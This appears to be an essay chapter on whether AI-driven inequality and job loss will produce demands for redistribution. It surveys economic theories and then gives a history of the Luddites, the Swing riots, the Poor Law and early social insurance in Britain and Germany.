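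In Meltzer and Richard's model, the poorer majority doesn't equalize incomes completely because voters know higher taxes lead people to work less, which leaves less to share. The median voter stops raising the tax when the lost earnings would outweigh her gain.

Acemoglu (2019), in *Institutional Change and Democratization*, a set of lecture notes, simplifies this by treating the lost earnings as a direct cost of taxation that rises faster than the tax rate. Suppose that at a tax rate of *t* this cost is *t*²/2 of mean income, so that a 10 percent tax wastes 0.5 percent of mean income and a 40 percent tax wastes 8 percent. Each person then receives

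(*t* − *t*²/2) × mean income

and the median voter ends up with

(1 − *t*) × median income + (*t* − *t*²/2) × mean income.

When the tax rate goes up slightly, she loses money in proportion to her own income and gains in proportion to (1 − *t*) times mean income. She is best off where these are equal, so that median income = (1 − *t*) × mean income. Rearranging gives the rate she chooses:

*t* = 1 − (median income / mean income).

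If mean income is $100,000 and the median voter earns $75,000, the ratio of her income to the mean is 0.75 and she chooses a 25 percent tax. She pays $18,750, receives $21,875 and comes out $3,125 ahead. At 40 percent she would gain only $2,000. If she earned $60,000 instead, the ratio would be 0.60 and she would choose the 40 percent tax, which would leave her $8,000 ahead.

The ratio can fall from 0.75 to 0.60 without anyone losing a job. If the median stays at $75,000 while gains at the top raise the mean to $125,000, the formula also gives 40 percent. By this theory, the fortunes of AI shareholders could increase demand for redistribution even at 4 percent unemployment. Layoffs that hit only a few percent of workers would have much less effect, because they would hardly change the median income.

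The prediction is most extreme if AI replaces human labor altogether. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) projects that labor's share of income would fall steeply once AI could do every economically valuable task better than people. If the median voter lived on her wages, the ratio would approach zero and her preferred tax rate would approach 100 percent.

The economist Holger Strulik gives another reason to expect higher taxes in a rich, automated economy. In his extension of the model, voters are reluctant to tax capital while it is scarce, because new machines make workers more productive and raise their wages. Once capital is abundant, more of it adds little to wages, so voters have less to lose by taxing it. They would have even less to lose if the new capital were software that replaced them.

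### Why unequal democracies often redistribute less

The American record doesn't fit the formula well. Median household income fell from about 84 percent of the mean in 1980 to about 70 percent in 2022, so under the formula the chosen tax rate should have risen from 16 to 30 percent. Over the same period, Congress cut the top income tax rate from 70 to 37 percent. Government transfers grew relative to income, but mostly through pensions and health care, and much of that growth came from an aging population.

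More careful tests have produced mixed results. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, applied a version of the model to US states between 1979 and 1991 and got different results from Meltzer and Richard's. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, acknowledge that the data often contradict the prediction and suggest that the effect of inequality depends on its source.

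One reason is that the decisive voter may not be the median earner. Poorer people vote less often, and in many countries some low-paid residents are not citizens. If the decisive voter earns 90 percent of the mean, the formula gives a tax rate of only 10 percent. Many people also misjudge their place in the income distribution, whereas Meltzer and Richard assume that voters are fully informed.

They also assume that an election is about a single issue. A voter can want higher taxes on the rich and still vote for a party that opposes them, because she cares more about immigration or abortion. Parties may also stop proposing those taxes. In Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2026), Acemoglu discusses his argument that college-educated elites took over liberal politics and abandoned its promise of shared prosperity. If he is right, low-paid workers lost their most natural advocates during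 the decades when inequality was rising.

The model leaves out capital, its most important omission for AI. Everyone in the model lives on wages or government transfers, but AI fortunes consist mostly of shares. Meltzer and Richard point out that a retiree with a lot of property may vote to tax other people's wages while opposing taxes on property. Families who own a little stock could do the same.

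### Insurance for people with good jobs

In the median-voter model, an accountant who earns $150,000 opposes redistribution because it costs her more than she gets back. She may feel differently if she thinks she could lose her job. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) describes a "risk-insurance model" in which people whose jobs are at risk from technology want more government help, such as better unemployment benefits or retraining, while people in safe jobs have no reason to want it.

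Support for the insurance depends on how widely the risk is spread. Suppose a program pays $40,000 a year to anyone who is out of work, and everyone with a job shares the cost equally. If 9 percent of workers are unemployed, each of the others pays about $3,960. That is close to a fair price for the accountant if her chance of unemployment is 9 percent, and she may be willing to pay extra for peace of mind. An electrician with a 1 percent chance pays the same amount for a benefit worth $400 a year on average, so he has a good reason to vote against the program.

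The cost to each worker also rises quickly as more people lose their jobs. At 2 percent unemployment, each worker would pay about $820, but at 50 percent each would have to pay the full $40,000. This is another reason support might peak before large layoffs begin. Under mass unemployment, the program would need money from the owners of AI as well as from people who still had jobs.

AI could create an unusually strong coalition for social insurance because it threatens office work. Lawyers and programmers vote more reliably than factory workers, have more money to donate and get politicians' attention more easily. If they felt as insecure about their jobs as factory workers do, political support for unemployment benefits might grow considerably.

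But professionals who feel threatened by technology may want something other than a safety net. Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, notes that educated workers increasingly feel at risk and raises the possibility that they will turn to right-wing populist parties, as some less educated workers exposed to technology have. Professionals may also expect to benefit from AI. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that workers who expect pay gains from AI to outweigh the risk to their jobs should want less redistribution, and Western European data support this. That finding is consistent with the insurance theory, since people who expect a raise have little reason to insure themselves, but it suggests that exposure to AI alone won't create a coalition for redistribution.

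Even a successful campaign might produce only modest redistribution. The accountant wants a benefit that replaces much of her salary for as long as she needs it, but a UBI of $1,000 a month would replace less than a tenth. Fear among professionals is therefore a better argument for generous unemployment benefits or wage insurance than for the most radical proposals.

### When the state has favored the rich

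In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the opening chapter of their book *Taxing the Rich*, the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage doubt that either self-interest or inequality explains much about when governments tax the rich. They collected top income and inheritance tax rates over two centuries in 20 countries, mainly in Western Europe and North America. They found that giving ordinary people the vote was not enough to produce high taxes on the rich, and they found only very weak evidence that governments raise those taxes in response to high inequality.

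One theory is that voters care about fairness but disagree about what it requires. Some think the rich should pay a higher tax rate because they can afford it. Others think treating citizens equally means charging everyone the same rate. When these are the only arguments, the rich usually pay rates not much higher than everyone else's.

Support for taxing the rich grows when people believe that the state has given the rich an unfair advantage. Scheve and Stasavage call the case for taxing that advantage away a compensatory argument. It can persuade people who normally prefer a flat tax, because they too object when the government favors some people over others.

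Mass war produced the most powerful arguments of this kind. Before 1914, even countries with an income tax never taxed high earners at more than 10 percent, according to *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, a Stanford News Service interview with Scheve. Then governments conscripted millions of men while leaving capital with its owners, some of whom profited from military orders. Britain's Labour Party demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of labor, and right-wing parties had to make concessions to stay electable.

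High taxes on the rich lasted for some time after the Second World War but became harder to defend as the memory of wartime sacrifice faded. Top rates fell even as average tax revenue in these countries rose from 20 percent of GDP in 1950 to 43 percent by the early twenty-first century. Political donations are a less plausible explanation for the cuts outside the United States. Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden did so in 2004, and private money plays a much smaller role in politics in both countries. Scheve and Stasavage accept that lobbying preserves particular tax breaks but doubt that it explains the overall pattern.

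By this theory, how people got rich from AI matters more than how rich they got. Many US states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax, which gives campaigners an obvious example of favoritism. Greg Casar's complaint that the tax code rewards companies for replacing workers is also a compensatory argument. Bernie Sanders's claim that AI companies built their products from humanity's books and conversations is not quite one, because it accuses the companies of taking something rather than the government of giving it to them. He would have a stronger case if the government had to rescue the companies after a crash.

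Even a bailout might not lead to much redistribution. The American bank rescues of 2008 infuriated many people, but the top income tax rate rose only from 35 to 39.6 percent, in 2013. Scheve and Stasavage point out that the most direct response to an unfair privilege is usually to remove it. Voters who resent a tax break for data centers can demand its repeal without seeking to tax shareholders' fortunes. A compensatory tax is easiest to justify when the government can't avoid favoring the rich, as in a war that requires both soldiers and weapons manufacturers.

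The rich may also be able to block the tax. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2021) studies up to 18 countries and argues that mass war leads to higher taxes on the rich only when elites lack the resources to prevent them. The owners of successful AI companies would have plenty of resources.

Scheve and Stasavage expect any peacetime increases in taxes on the rich to be moderate. They suggest that campaigners point to cases where people at the very top pay a lower effective rate than people who are well off, which offends even supporters of a flat tax. According to a Cato Institute review of their book, *Taxing the Rich*, the outcome they explain is in practice a top rate above 50 percent. A 3 percent tax on AI revenue therefore doesn't require a world war, but taking half of every large AI company might require something comparable.

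### Concessions under threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them because the elites feared revolution. One example is Britain, where riots preceded the electoral reform of 1832.

In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model, a rich minority rules a poor majority that occasionally gets a chance to revolt. The rich can offer money to keep the peace, but they can stop paying as soon as the danger passes. Suppose they pay each poor person $10,000 in any year when a revolt is possible and nothing in other years. If revolt is possible nine years out of ten, the offer is worth an average of $9,000 a year. If it is possible one year in ten, the offer is worth only $1,000 a year, and the poor may do better by revolting while they can. The rich then have to offer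 something they can't easily take back, which in the nineteenth century was the vote.

Oddly, this implies that a well-organized working class may win redistribution instead of political power. Acemoglu and Robinson use it to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without giving workers real control of the government, while Britain and France extended the vote. They also describe South Korea and Taiwan, where governments worried about communism gave land to the rural poor decades before either country became a democracy. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland under a 1949 reform, which is more radical than almost anything politicians have proposed in response to AI.

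Historians and political scientists still argue about how much fear of revolt explains democratic reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany came just before democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. But the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* cites research showing that governments lacked the administrative capacity for redistributive taxation before they extended the vote. If so, elites could not have offered the cash payments that Acemoglu and Robinson imagine.

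Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, so the closest equivalent to winning it would be another benefit that is hard to withdraw, such as shares in individual accounts. The theory implies that people should insist on such a benefit if they expect their leverage to be brief. If unions could threaten a general strike every year, ordinary benefits would be safer, because any government that cut them would risk a strike.

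AI executives who propose wealth funds and basic incomes may already be making concessions of this kind. They may also be sincere, or want good publicity. If their offers grew during unrest and shrank when it ended, that would suggest they were concessions, but there is little unrest now to test this with. The model also makes revolt look too easy, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that any attempted revolution succeeds and that the poor act together. Real revolutionaries have to persuade frightened people to take part and then defeat the police.

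### Losing the power to bargain

The theories so far treat disruption as a reason for people to demand redistribution. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could also take away people's ability to get it. Governments pay for schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and companies offer good salaries because they need skilled workers. If AI did the work instead, neither would gain financially from looking after people.

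Drago and Laine compare this future to countries that depend on oil or mineral income. Governments there don't need a productive population to raise money, and many neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, but they treated their citizens very differently. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. Drago and Laine quote researchers who attribute such differences partly to how much rulers feared losing power.

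That explanation resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's, but Drago and Laine doubt that rulers' fear of revolt would protect people from an AI-powered state. Better surveillance would help rulers find opponents early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising without soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Rulers who made concessions could withdraw them later.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to democracies in *Position*, a paper on what they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that citizens can lose power without a coup or sudden takeover. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less incentive to represent its citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages. AI companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in ways that make them richer still.

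AI may make it harder for workers to organize. In *Who Should Own the Robots?* (The New Republic, July 2026), Paolo Natali argues that AI eliminates people's roles before they have time to form a class identity. Miners worked side by side for decades and could stop production together. Programmers have rarely belonged to unions, and Natali describes one who sounded proud to have become a manager of AI agents. Someone who sees himself as a manager is unlikely to join a strike, and the strike would achieve little if the agents kept working. Natali would therefore give displaced workers a share of the capital that replaced them.

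Competition between countries is another obstacle to redistribution. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a UBI could fall behind countries that let the companies reinvest the money. The companies would presumably make this argument to every government. The obstacle would be smaller for taxes on things that are hard to move, such as data centers already connected to a power grid.

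Contrary to the usual forecast, these theories imply that campaigners for redistribution would have their best chance before mass unemployment, while employers and governments still need workers. Mass unemployment would make people want redistribution more but leave them less able to get it. By that standard there is still time, because governments still rely heavily on taxing workers. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average developed country in 2022, and individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue.

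Retired people are a serious problem for this theory. They produce little that employers need and can't go on strike, yet they receive some of the largest transfers in most rich countries, because they vote in large numbers and most other voters hope to retire someday. Pensioners did earn their benefits by working, which a 23-year-old who never found a job can't claim. Still, they show that people can keep a good deal of political power after they stop working, as long as elections still decide who governs.

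Norway supports the same point. It had been a stable democracy for decades when it discovered oil, and its public fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept the example but warn that few countries govern themselves as well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also accepts that governments could lose interest in citizens whose labor has no value. It doubts that the leaders of states and AI companies would lose power too, but their staying in power would give little reason to expect redistribution.

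*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. People who are losing influence still have some, and they could use it to interrupt that progress, for example by refusing to let companies build data centers in their towns. In an established democracy, lost bargaining power will probably lower people's wages long before it prevents them from voting for higher taxes. The longer-term danger is harder to dismiss, but also harder to test, because no government yet depends on AI for most of its revenue.

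### If institutions set the pace

All of these theories work differently if the disruption is slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that society will change only as fast as people and organizations do. A hospital with software that can read scans may still need years to change its procedures, contracts and legal responsibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

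Kapoor and his co-authors do not address radical redistribution directly, but their view makes a sudden political opening less likely. Goldman estimates that AI could displace 15 million American workers. Over two years, that would be 625,000 a month, more than a third of all layoffs and discharges in an ordinary month, and hard to miss. Over 20 years, it would be 62,500 a month, less than 4 percent of the ordinary total. Some of those workers would retire, students would choose other careers, and politicians could respond by extending unemployment benefits or paying for retraining. Existing programs might grow a good deal over two decades without Congress ever feeling forced to create a UBI.

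Opponents of AI could slow it further. Kapoor and colleagues list political pushback, regulation and professional norms among the obstacles that limit AI's effects. If professions and local governments keep AI out, they prevent some of the job losses that a movement for redistribution would need. For example, a ban on AI legal advice would protect lawyers' incomes and give them less reason to support a guaranteed income.

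Even if AI changes the economy slowly on average, some of its effects could be sudden. If companies again concentrate automation layoffs in recessions, 20 years of change could happen in two or three bursts. Investors betting on future profits can also create enormous fortunes within months, before organizations have changed, and a crash could destroy those fortunes just as quickly. Slow organizational change would therefore do less to delay a campaign for a wealth tax.

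Many people in the AI industry expect AI systems to soon automate AI research, quickly surpass the most capable humans and perhaps compress a century of technological progress into a decade (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). If they are right, Congress would have to work much faster than usual. The Affordable Care Act's main insurance coverage began in January 2014, nearly four years after President Obama signed the law in March 2010.

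However, governments can act quickly in an emergency. In 2020 the US Treasury began sending $1,200 payments to most adults about a month after the president declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Congress approved two more rounds, the last in March 2021, and then stopped. A sudden AI shock could make direct payments politically possible within weeks, but Congress could end them just as easily once the emergency passed.

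### Observations that would help decide between the theories

Several of these theories could be partly right at once, since voters might want more redistribution while losing the power to get it. Different events would still make each theory more or less credible.

| Theory | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter | Redistribution grows most where median income falls furthest behind the mean, even without large layoffs | The gap widens for years and voters choose no more redistribution |
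| Insurance | Professionals who start to fear for their jobs switch to parties that promise better benefits | They switch to parties that promise to restrict AI or immigration instead |
| State favoritism | Heavy taxes on AI fortunes pass after a bailout or another obvious favor to the companies | Heavy taxes pass in peacetime because of inequality alone |
| Threat of revolt | Companies and governments offer more during strikes and riots, and less when calm returns | The largest concessions come in calm periods, or governments respond to unrest only with force |
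| Lost bargaining power | Benefits shrink as governments come to depend on AI profits instead of wages | People without jobs win generous benefits at the ballot box and keep them |
| Slow institutions | Job losses spread over decades and governments adjust existing programs | AI pushes up unemployment by several points within a year or two, without a recession |

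## Machine-breaking, poor relief and social insurance in industrial Europe

Britain industrialized first, so it offers the longest record of what happens politically after machines replace workers. When the Luddites began smashing machines in 1811, the government sent troops, and the next year Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Britain did not introduce national unemployment insurance until 1911, and by then most of the pressure for it came from sources other than mechanization.

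### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were textile workers who destroyed machines in the English Midlands and North, mostly in 1811 and 1812, in the name of a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. They mainly objected to how employers used machines, though people now use the word for anyone who dislikes technology. As Randall (2006) explains in *'Engines of Mischief'*, most stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire rented their knitting frames and earned a set price per piece. By 1811 trade was poor and employers were cutting those prices. Some had also begun making cheap stockings from flat cloth knitted on wide frames, which knitters had long accepted for other products. Women and apprentices could do this work with little training. In November 1811, Luddites who broke into one house smashed the wide frames and left the standard ones alone.

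At first the violence worked fairly well. Within weeks of the March 1811 attacks, Nottingham's hosiers, the merchants who employed the knitters, recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings, and some raised pay in November. But nobody could enforce these agreements. A hosier who kept to the agreed price could lose business to one who didn't, and the attacks resumed once many hosiers were clearly ignoring the agreements.

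The knitters therefore asked Parliament to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected their bill in July 1812. That spring, Parliament had already made frame-breaking punishable by death instead of up to 14 years in a penal colony. The new law didn't help the authorities catch anyone. Nottingham's town clerk warned that his informers would stop talking if their evidence could get a man hanged.

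The conflict in Yorkshire was closer to modern fears about automation. Croppers, who finished woolen cloth by hand, faced shearing frames that could eliminate their trade, and in 1809 Parliament had repealed the old laws that protected them. The croppers smashed the machines in small workshops or frightened the owners into taking them down. Large mills were harder targets. In April 1812 soldiers and the owner of a fortified mill at Rawfolds drove off a large crowd of attackers, two of whom died, and later that month Luddites murdered another mill owner. In Lancashire, weavers attacked steam-powered looms while crowds rioted over food prices.

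The government sent 12,000 troops to the affected regions, according to the history blog Executed Today. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813. Scattered attacks continued until 1816, when Luddites destroyed more than 50 lace machines in Loughborough, after which the owner moved his business to Devon.

One policy change did help workers. To fight Napoleon, Britain had imposed trade restrictions called the Orders in Council. In response, the United States closed its ports to British ships, and textile makers lost a major market. The government repealed the orders in June 1812, and manufacturing slowly revived from then on, according to the website History Home. Manufacturers wanted the repeal as much as their workers did. It took nothing from employers, which is presumably one reason it was easier to win than a law on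 piece rates.

### Output rose faster than wages

Workers who accepted the machines also waited a long time to benefit from them. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) estimates that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in 1845, just before the pattern changed. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

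Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce at first, so owners of capital earned high returns. The profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth, and labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to about half. Owners reinvested much of their profits, and once the economy had enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to keep pace with output. Labor's share took until around 1900 to recover.

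Other economic historians dispute almost every number in this account. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) used newer data and found that output per worker rose by 38 percent between 1780 and 1840. Allen's own index of living costs implies that real wages rose by 18 percent, while two other estimates that Crafts cites put the increase at 35 and 46.5 percent. If the highest estimate is right, real wages grew faster than output per worker and there was no pause.

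Crafts's main objection is that labor's share of national income should be calculated by dividing wages by the prices of what the country produces, whereas dividing them by the prices of what workers buy measures living standards. The two sets of prices diverged because factory goods such as cotton cloth were getting much cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on food and rent. By Crafts's calculation, labor's share rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44.4 percent. Profits still grew as a share of income, but at the expense of landlords. Crafts concludes that economists will have to look elsewhere for a precedent for technology seriously reducing labor's share.

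In both accounts, living standards improved slowly for decades, but slow improvement alone didn't determine whom people blamed. Britain also taxed imported grain under the Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive and protected landowners' incomes. Manufacturers financed a large campaign against the tax, and Parliament abolished it in 1846, long before most workers could vote. A popular movement against a rich elite therefore succeeded, but the elite was the landed aristocracy, and many factory owners supported the movement.

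### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm laborers had also rebelled by then. Threshing, the work of beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began destroying the machines, and the unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. The rioters signed their threats with the name of another invented leader, "Captain Swing".

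Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They located the machines using newspaper advertisements, such as notices of farms for sale, and agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1 percent of those with a machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

This comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth got around this problem by comparing parishes with different soils. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers tended to grow on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Before 1830, parishes with light soil were no more prone to riots than others, so if they had more riots once the machines had spread, the machines were the likely reason. By this method, each additional machine led to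 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, compared with an average of 0.3 per parish.

That estimate is too large to take literally. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one, so the records probably miss almost nine in ten machines. If each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, the effect is roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still more than double the average number of riots per parish.

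Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots required underlying conditions as well as a trigger. The harvest had been poor, and landlords had enclosed much of the common land where laborers used to graze animals. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in parishes near them, where laborers who lost their winter work could look for factory jobs. Caprettini and Voth call these last comparisons only suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups.

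The army put down the riots, and judges passed 252 death sentences, though most of the condemned men were transported to Australia instead. The abstract of a 2017 draft, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the areas affected by the riots. The abstract and conclusions of the published paper omit this finding, so it is weak evidence. Even if it is true, the laborers delayed the technology without getting a share of the gains.

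### Did the riots widen the vote?

The Swing riots may have helped pass the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote and moved seats in Parliament from nearly deserted boroughs to growing industrial cities. The Whigs' reform bill survived its second reading in the House of Commons by one vote in March 1831. The prime minister then asked the king for an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform.

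Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the 1831 election results with earlier ones. Each additional riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots raised this share from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 48.1 percent, compared with an actual share of 56.6 percent in 1831. They attribute about half of the increase to the riots, although 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to 38 percent.

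The riots spread outward from Kent along the roads, so Aidt and Franck also estimated their effect using each constituency's walking distance from the village where the riots began. These estimates are about five times as large, enough to account for the whole Whig gain. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. This suggests that they were probably not just concentrated in places that already favored the Whigs.

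Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the larger estimates are so high only because Aidt and Franck assumed that every riot had the same effect everywhere. He concludes that the historical evidence doesn't support the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill, or that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs. Alarming news also came from France, where revolutionaries had overthrown the king in July 1830. Research described by Democratic Audit found that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75 percent higher odds of suffrage reform in neighboring countries.

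The smaller estimate seems safer, and it suggests that technology played a modest part in the Reform Act. Threshing machines caused some of the riots, and the riots probably won the Whigs some of their seats. But the Whigs had wanted to give property owners the vote long before the riots, and the bill still needed the king's help to pass the House of Lords in 1832, after further unrest in the cities.

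The laborers got nothing from the Act. It increased the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to 4 to 6 percent, and the new borough voters were householders whose property was worth at least £10 a year in rent. If this was a concession under threat, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies, the elite made it to keep shopkeepers and manufacturers from siding with the rioters.

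### How Parliament cut poor relief

Two years later the newly elected Parliament cut poor relief for the laborers. Since around 1600, English parishes had been legally required to support their poor, using a local property tax. In 1795, after a bad harvest had raised the price of bread, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire set a minimum weekly income for working families that rose with the price of a loaf. If a family earned less than the minimum, the parish paid the difference. When a large standard loaf cost 1 shilling (12 pence), the minimum was 3 shillings for a man plus 1 shilling and 6 pence each for his wife and children, or 7 shillings and 6 pence for a couple with two children. If the loaf rose to 1 shilling and 4 pence, that family's minimum rose to 9 shillings and 6 pence.

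This was a guaranteed income, and it had an extreme form of a problem such schemes still face, which is that aid falls as earnings rise. If the father earned 6 shillings, the parish added 1 shilling and 6 pence. If he found work that paid 7 shillings, the parish added only 6 pence, and the family was no better off. Farmers could also cut wages and leave other taxpayers to make up the difference. The scale was never national law, though, and practice varied widely. Many parishes instead paid allowances to large families or supported unemployed men through the winter.

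Poor relief may also have kept people in places with too little work. Allen notes that the Speenhamland system in effect paid men to stay in the countryside. This would have discouraged them from moving to industrial towns, and such migration seems to have reduced unrest in the areas around those towns.

In 1832 the government appointed a royal commission to investigate the Poor Laws. According to Aidt and Franck, the commission attributed 300 of 410 cases of rioting to low wages and unemployment, and the other 110 to agitators or beer shops. The commissioners believed that relief was itself a cause of low wages, because it made laborers idle and encouraged them to have children they could not support, so they did not see the findings as an argument for more generous relief.

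The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 followed their advice. It aimed to replace cash payments to healthy adults with a place in a workhouse, where conditions were supposed to be worse than those of the poorest independent laborer. Spending on relief fell from about £7 million in 1832 to about £4 million in 1837, partly because of good harvests. Local officials never fully applied the rules, partly because a workhouse cost more per person than a small allowance. Most recipients continued to live at home.

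Later research has been more favorable to the old system. The economist Mark Blaug argued in 1963 that the commissioners had cause and effect backwards, and that parishes supplemented wages because wages were already low and farm work was seasonal. But the Act had passed 129 years earlier. A program can lose political support because people believe it discourages work, whether or not they are right.

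The 1834 law also fits the median-voter theory better than it might seem. Widening the vote in 1832 from the rich to the comfortably off made the government less generous to the poor, because the decisive voter was now a property owner who paid the local tax and would probably never need relief himself.

### Workers gain votes and unions

The new Poor Law enraged many workers and drew some of them into Chartism, a mass movement that began in 1838. Handloom weavers, whose trade the power loom was destroying, were prominent among its supporters. Yet the movement's six demands concerned only elections and Parliament, starting with a vote for every man. Chartists expected that a Parliament elected by workers would deal with wages and relief. More than 3 million people signed their petition of 1842, but the House of Commons voted 287 to 49 against considering it.

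The Reform Act may have helped create this movement, even though it denied most of the movement's members the vote, because each reform gave campaigners more reason to organize for the next one. PoliSciData's *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* summarizes research by Toke Aidt and Gabriel Leon-Ablan, who found that petitioning increased in areas that gained representation in 1832, partly because local people had become better organized.

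Parliament gave the vote to many urban workers in 1867 and to most farm laborers in 1884. Both reforms followed large protests, but Aidt and Franck point out that reform organizations and politicians led them, whereas the Swing riots had no political leadership. Parliament also permitted peaceful picketing in 1859 and gave unions full legal recognition in 1871, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*.

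Workers made these gains in the decades when real wages were rising quickly. The new voters and union members were mostly people whose labor employers wanted, such as engineers and cotton spinners. By 1867 few handloom weavers were left, so the workers whom machines had harmed most were largely absent from the coalition that eventually won.

### Bismarck's insurance

Germany created the first national system of social insurance, mainly to weaken socialism. Otto von Bismarck, the conservative chancellor, had banned socialist organizations and newspapers in 1878. But socialists could still run for the national parliament, and all men over 25 could vote, so he also tried to win over their voters. Parliament passed sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and disability and old-age pensions in 1889.

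Bismarck's social insurance programs were modest. Workers paid two-thirds of the cost of sickness insurance themselves, and the old-age pension started at 70. Bismarck wanted the state to pay a large share so that workers would feel grateful to it, but parliament allowed only a subsidy for pensions. He also hoped the programs would stop socialism, but the socialists' share of the vote rose from about 9 percent in 1877 to about 20 percent in 1890. The system lasted, however, and Germany still finances health care and pensions mainly through contributions from workers and employers.

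Industrial technology helped bring about one of these laws, accident insurance. Factory machines injured many workers, who usually had to prove in court that their employer was at fault. Accident insurance replaced those lawsuits with automatic payments. But none of the three programs covered a healthy worker whose job had disappeared, and Germany did not adopt national unemployment insurance until 1927.

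### The People's Budget

In 1909, Britain's Liberal chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, needed about £16 million for new battleships and for the old-age pensions that Parliament had approved the year before. He proposed higher income and inheritance taxes, an additional "super-tax" on incomes above £5,000 and a 20 percent tax on increases in the value of land.

He campaigned for it as a left-wing populist would today, telling one audience that a duke cost as much to maintain as two battleships. He argued that landowners grew rich without effort when a city expanded around their fields. AI's critics similarly argue that companies profit from books and conversations that other people produced.

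The House of Lords, which had not blocked a budget in more than two centuries, rejected the 1909 People's Budget by 350 votes to 75. The Liberals lost their majority in the election that followed, but they stayed in power with the support of Labour and Irish nationalists and passed the budget in April 1910. The Irish members mainly wanted self-government for Ireland, which the Lords could block. The budget's radical taxes became law because the government won Irish votes by committing to limit the Lords' power.

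The land tax required officials to value nearly every property in the country, raised very little money and had been abolished by 1920. The super-tax survived and grew. The First World War pushed the highest rate of income tax, including the super-tax, from about 8 percent in 1910 to above 50 percent by 1918.

The National Insurance Act of 1911 added health insurance and Britain's first compulsory unemployment insurance, which paid 7 shillings a week. The unemployment scheme covered about 2.25 million workers in industries such as shipbuilding and construction. The government chose these industries because they regularly laid people off in winter or in recessions, and most of those workers could expect to be rehired. Payments stopped after 15 weeks at most, even for someone whose occupation had disappeared.

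The causes of all these reforms overlap, but technology was never the main one.

| Reform | Technology | Votes and organization | War, unrest and fear of socialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform Act, 1832 | Some: threshing machines helped cause the Swing riots | Strong: the Whigs already wanted reform, and middle-class groups campaigned for it | Strong: revolution in France and unrest in English cities |
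| Poor Law, 1834 | Slight: machines added to winter unemployment | Strong: the new voters paid for relief | Some: the riots made the old system look like a failure |
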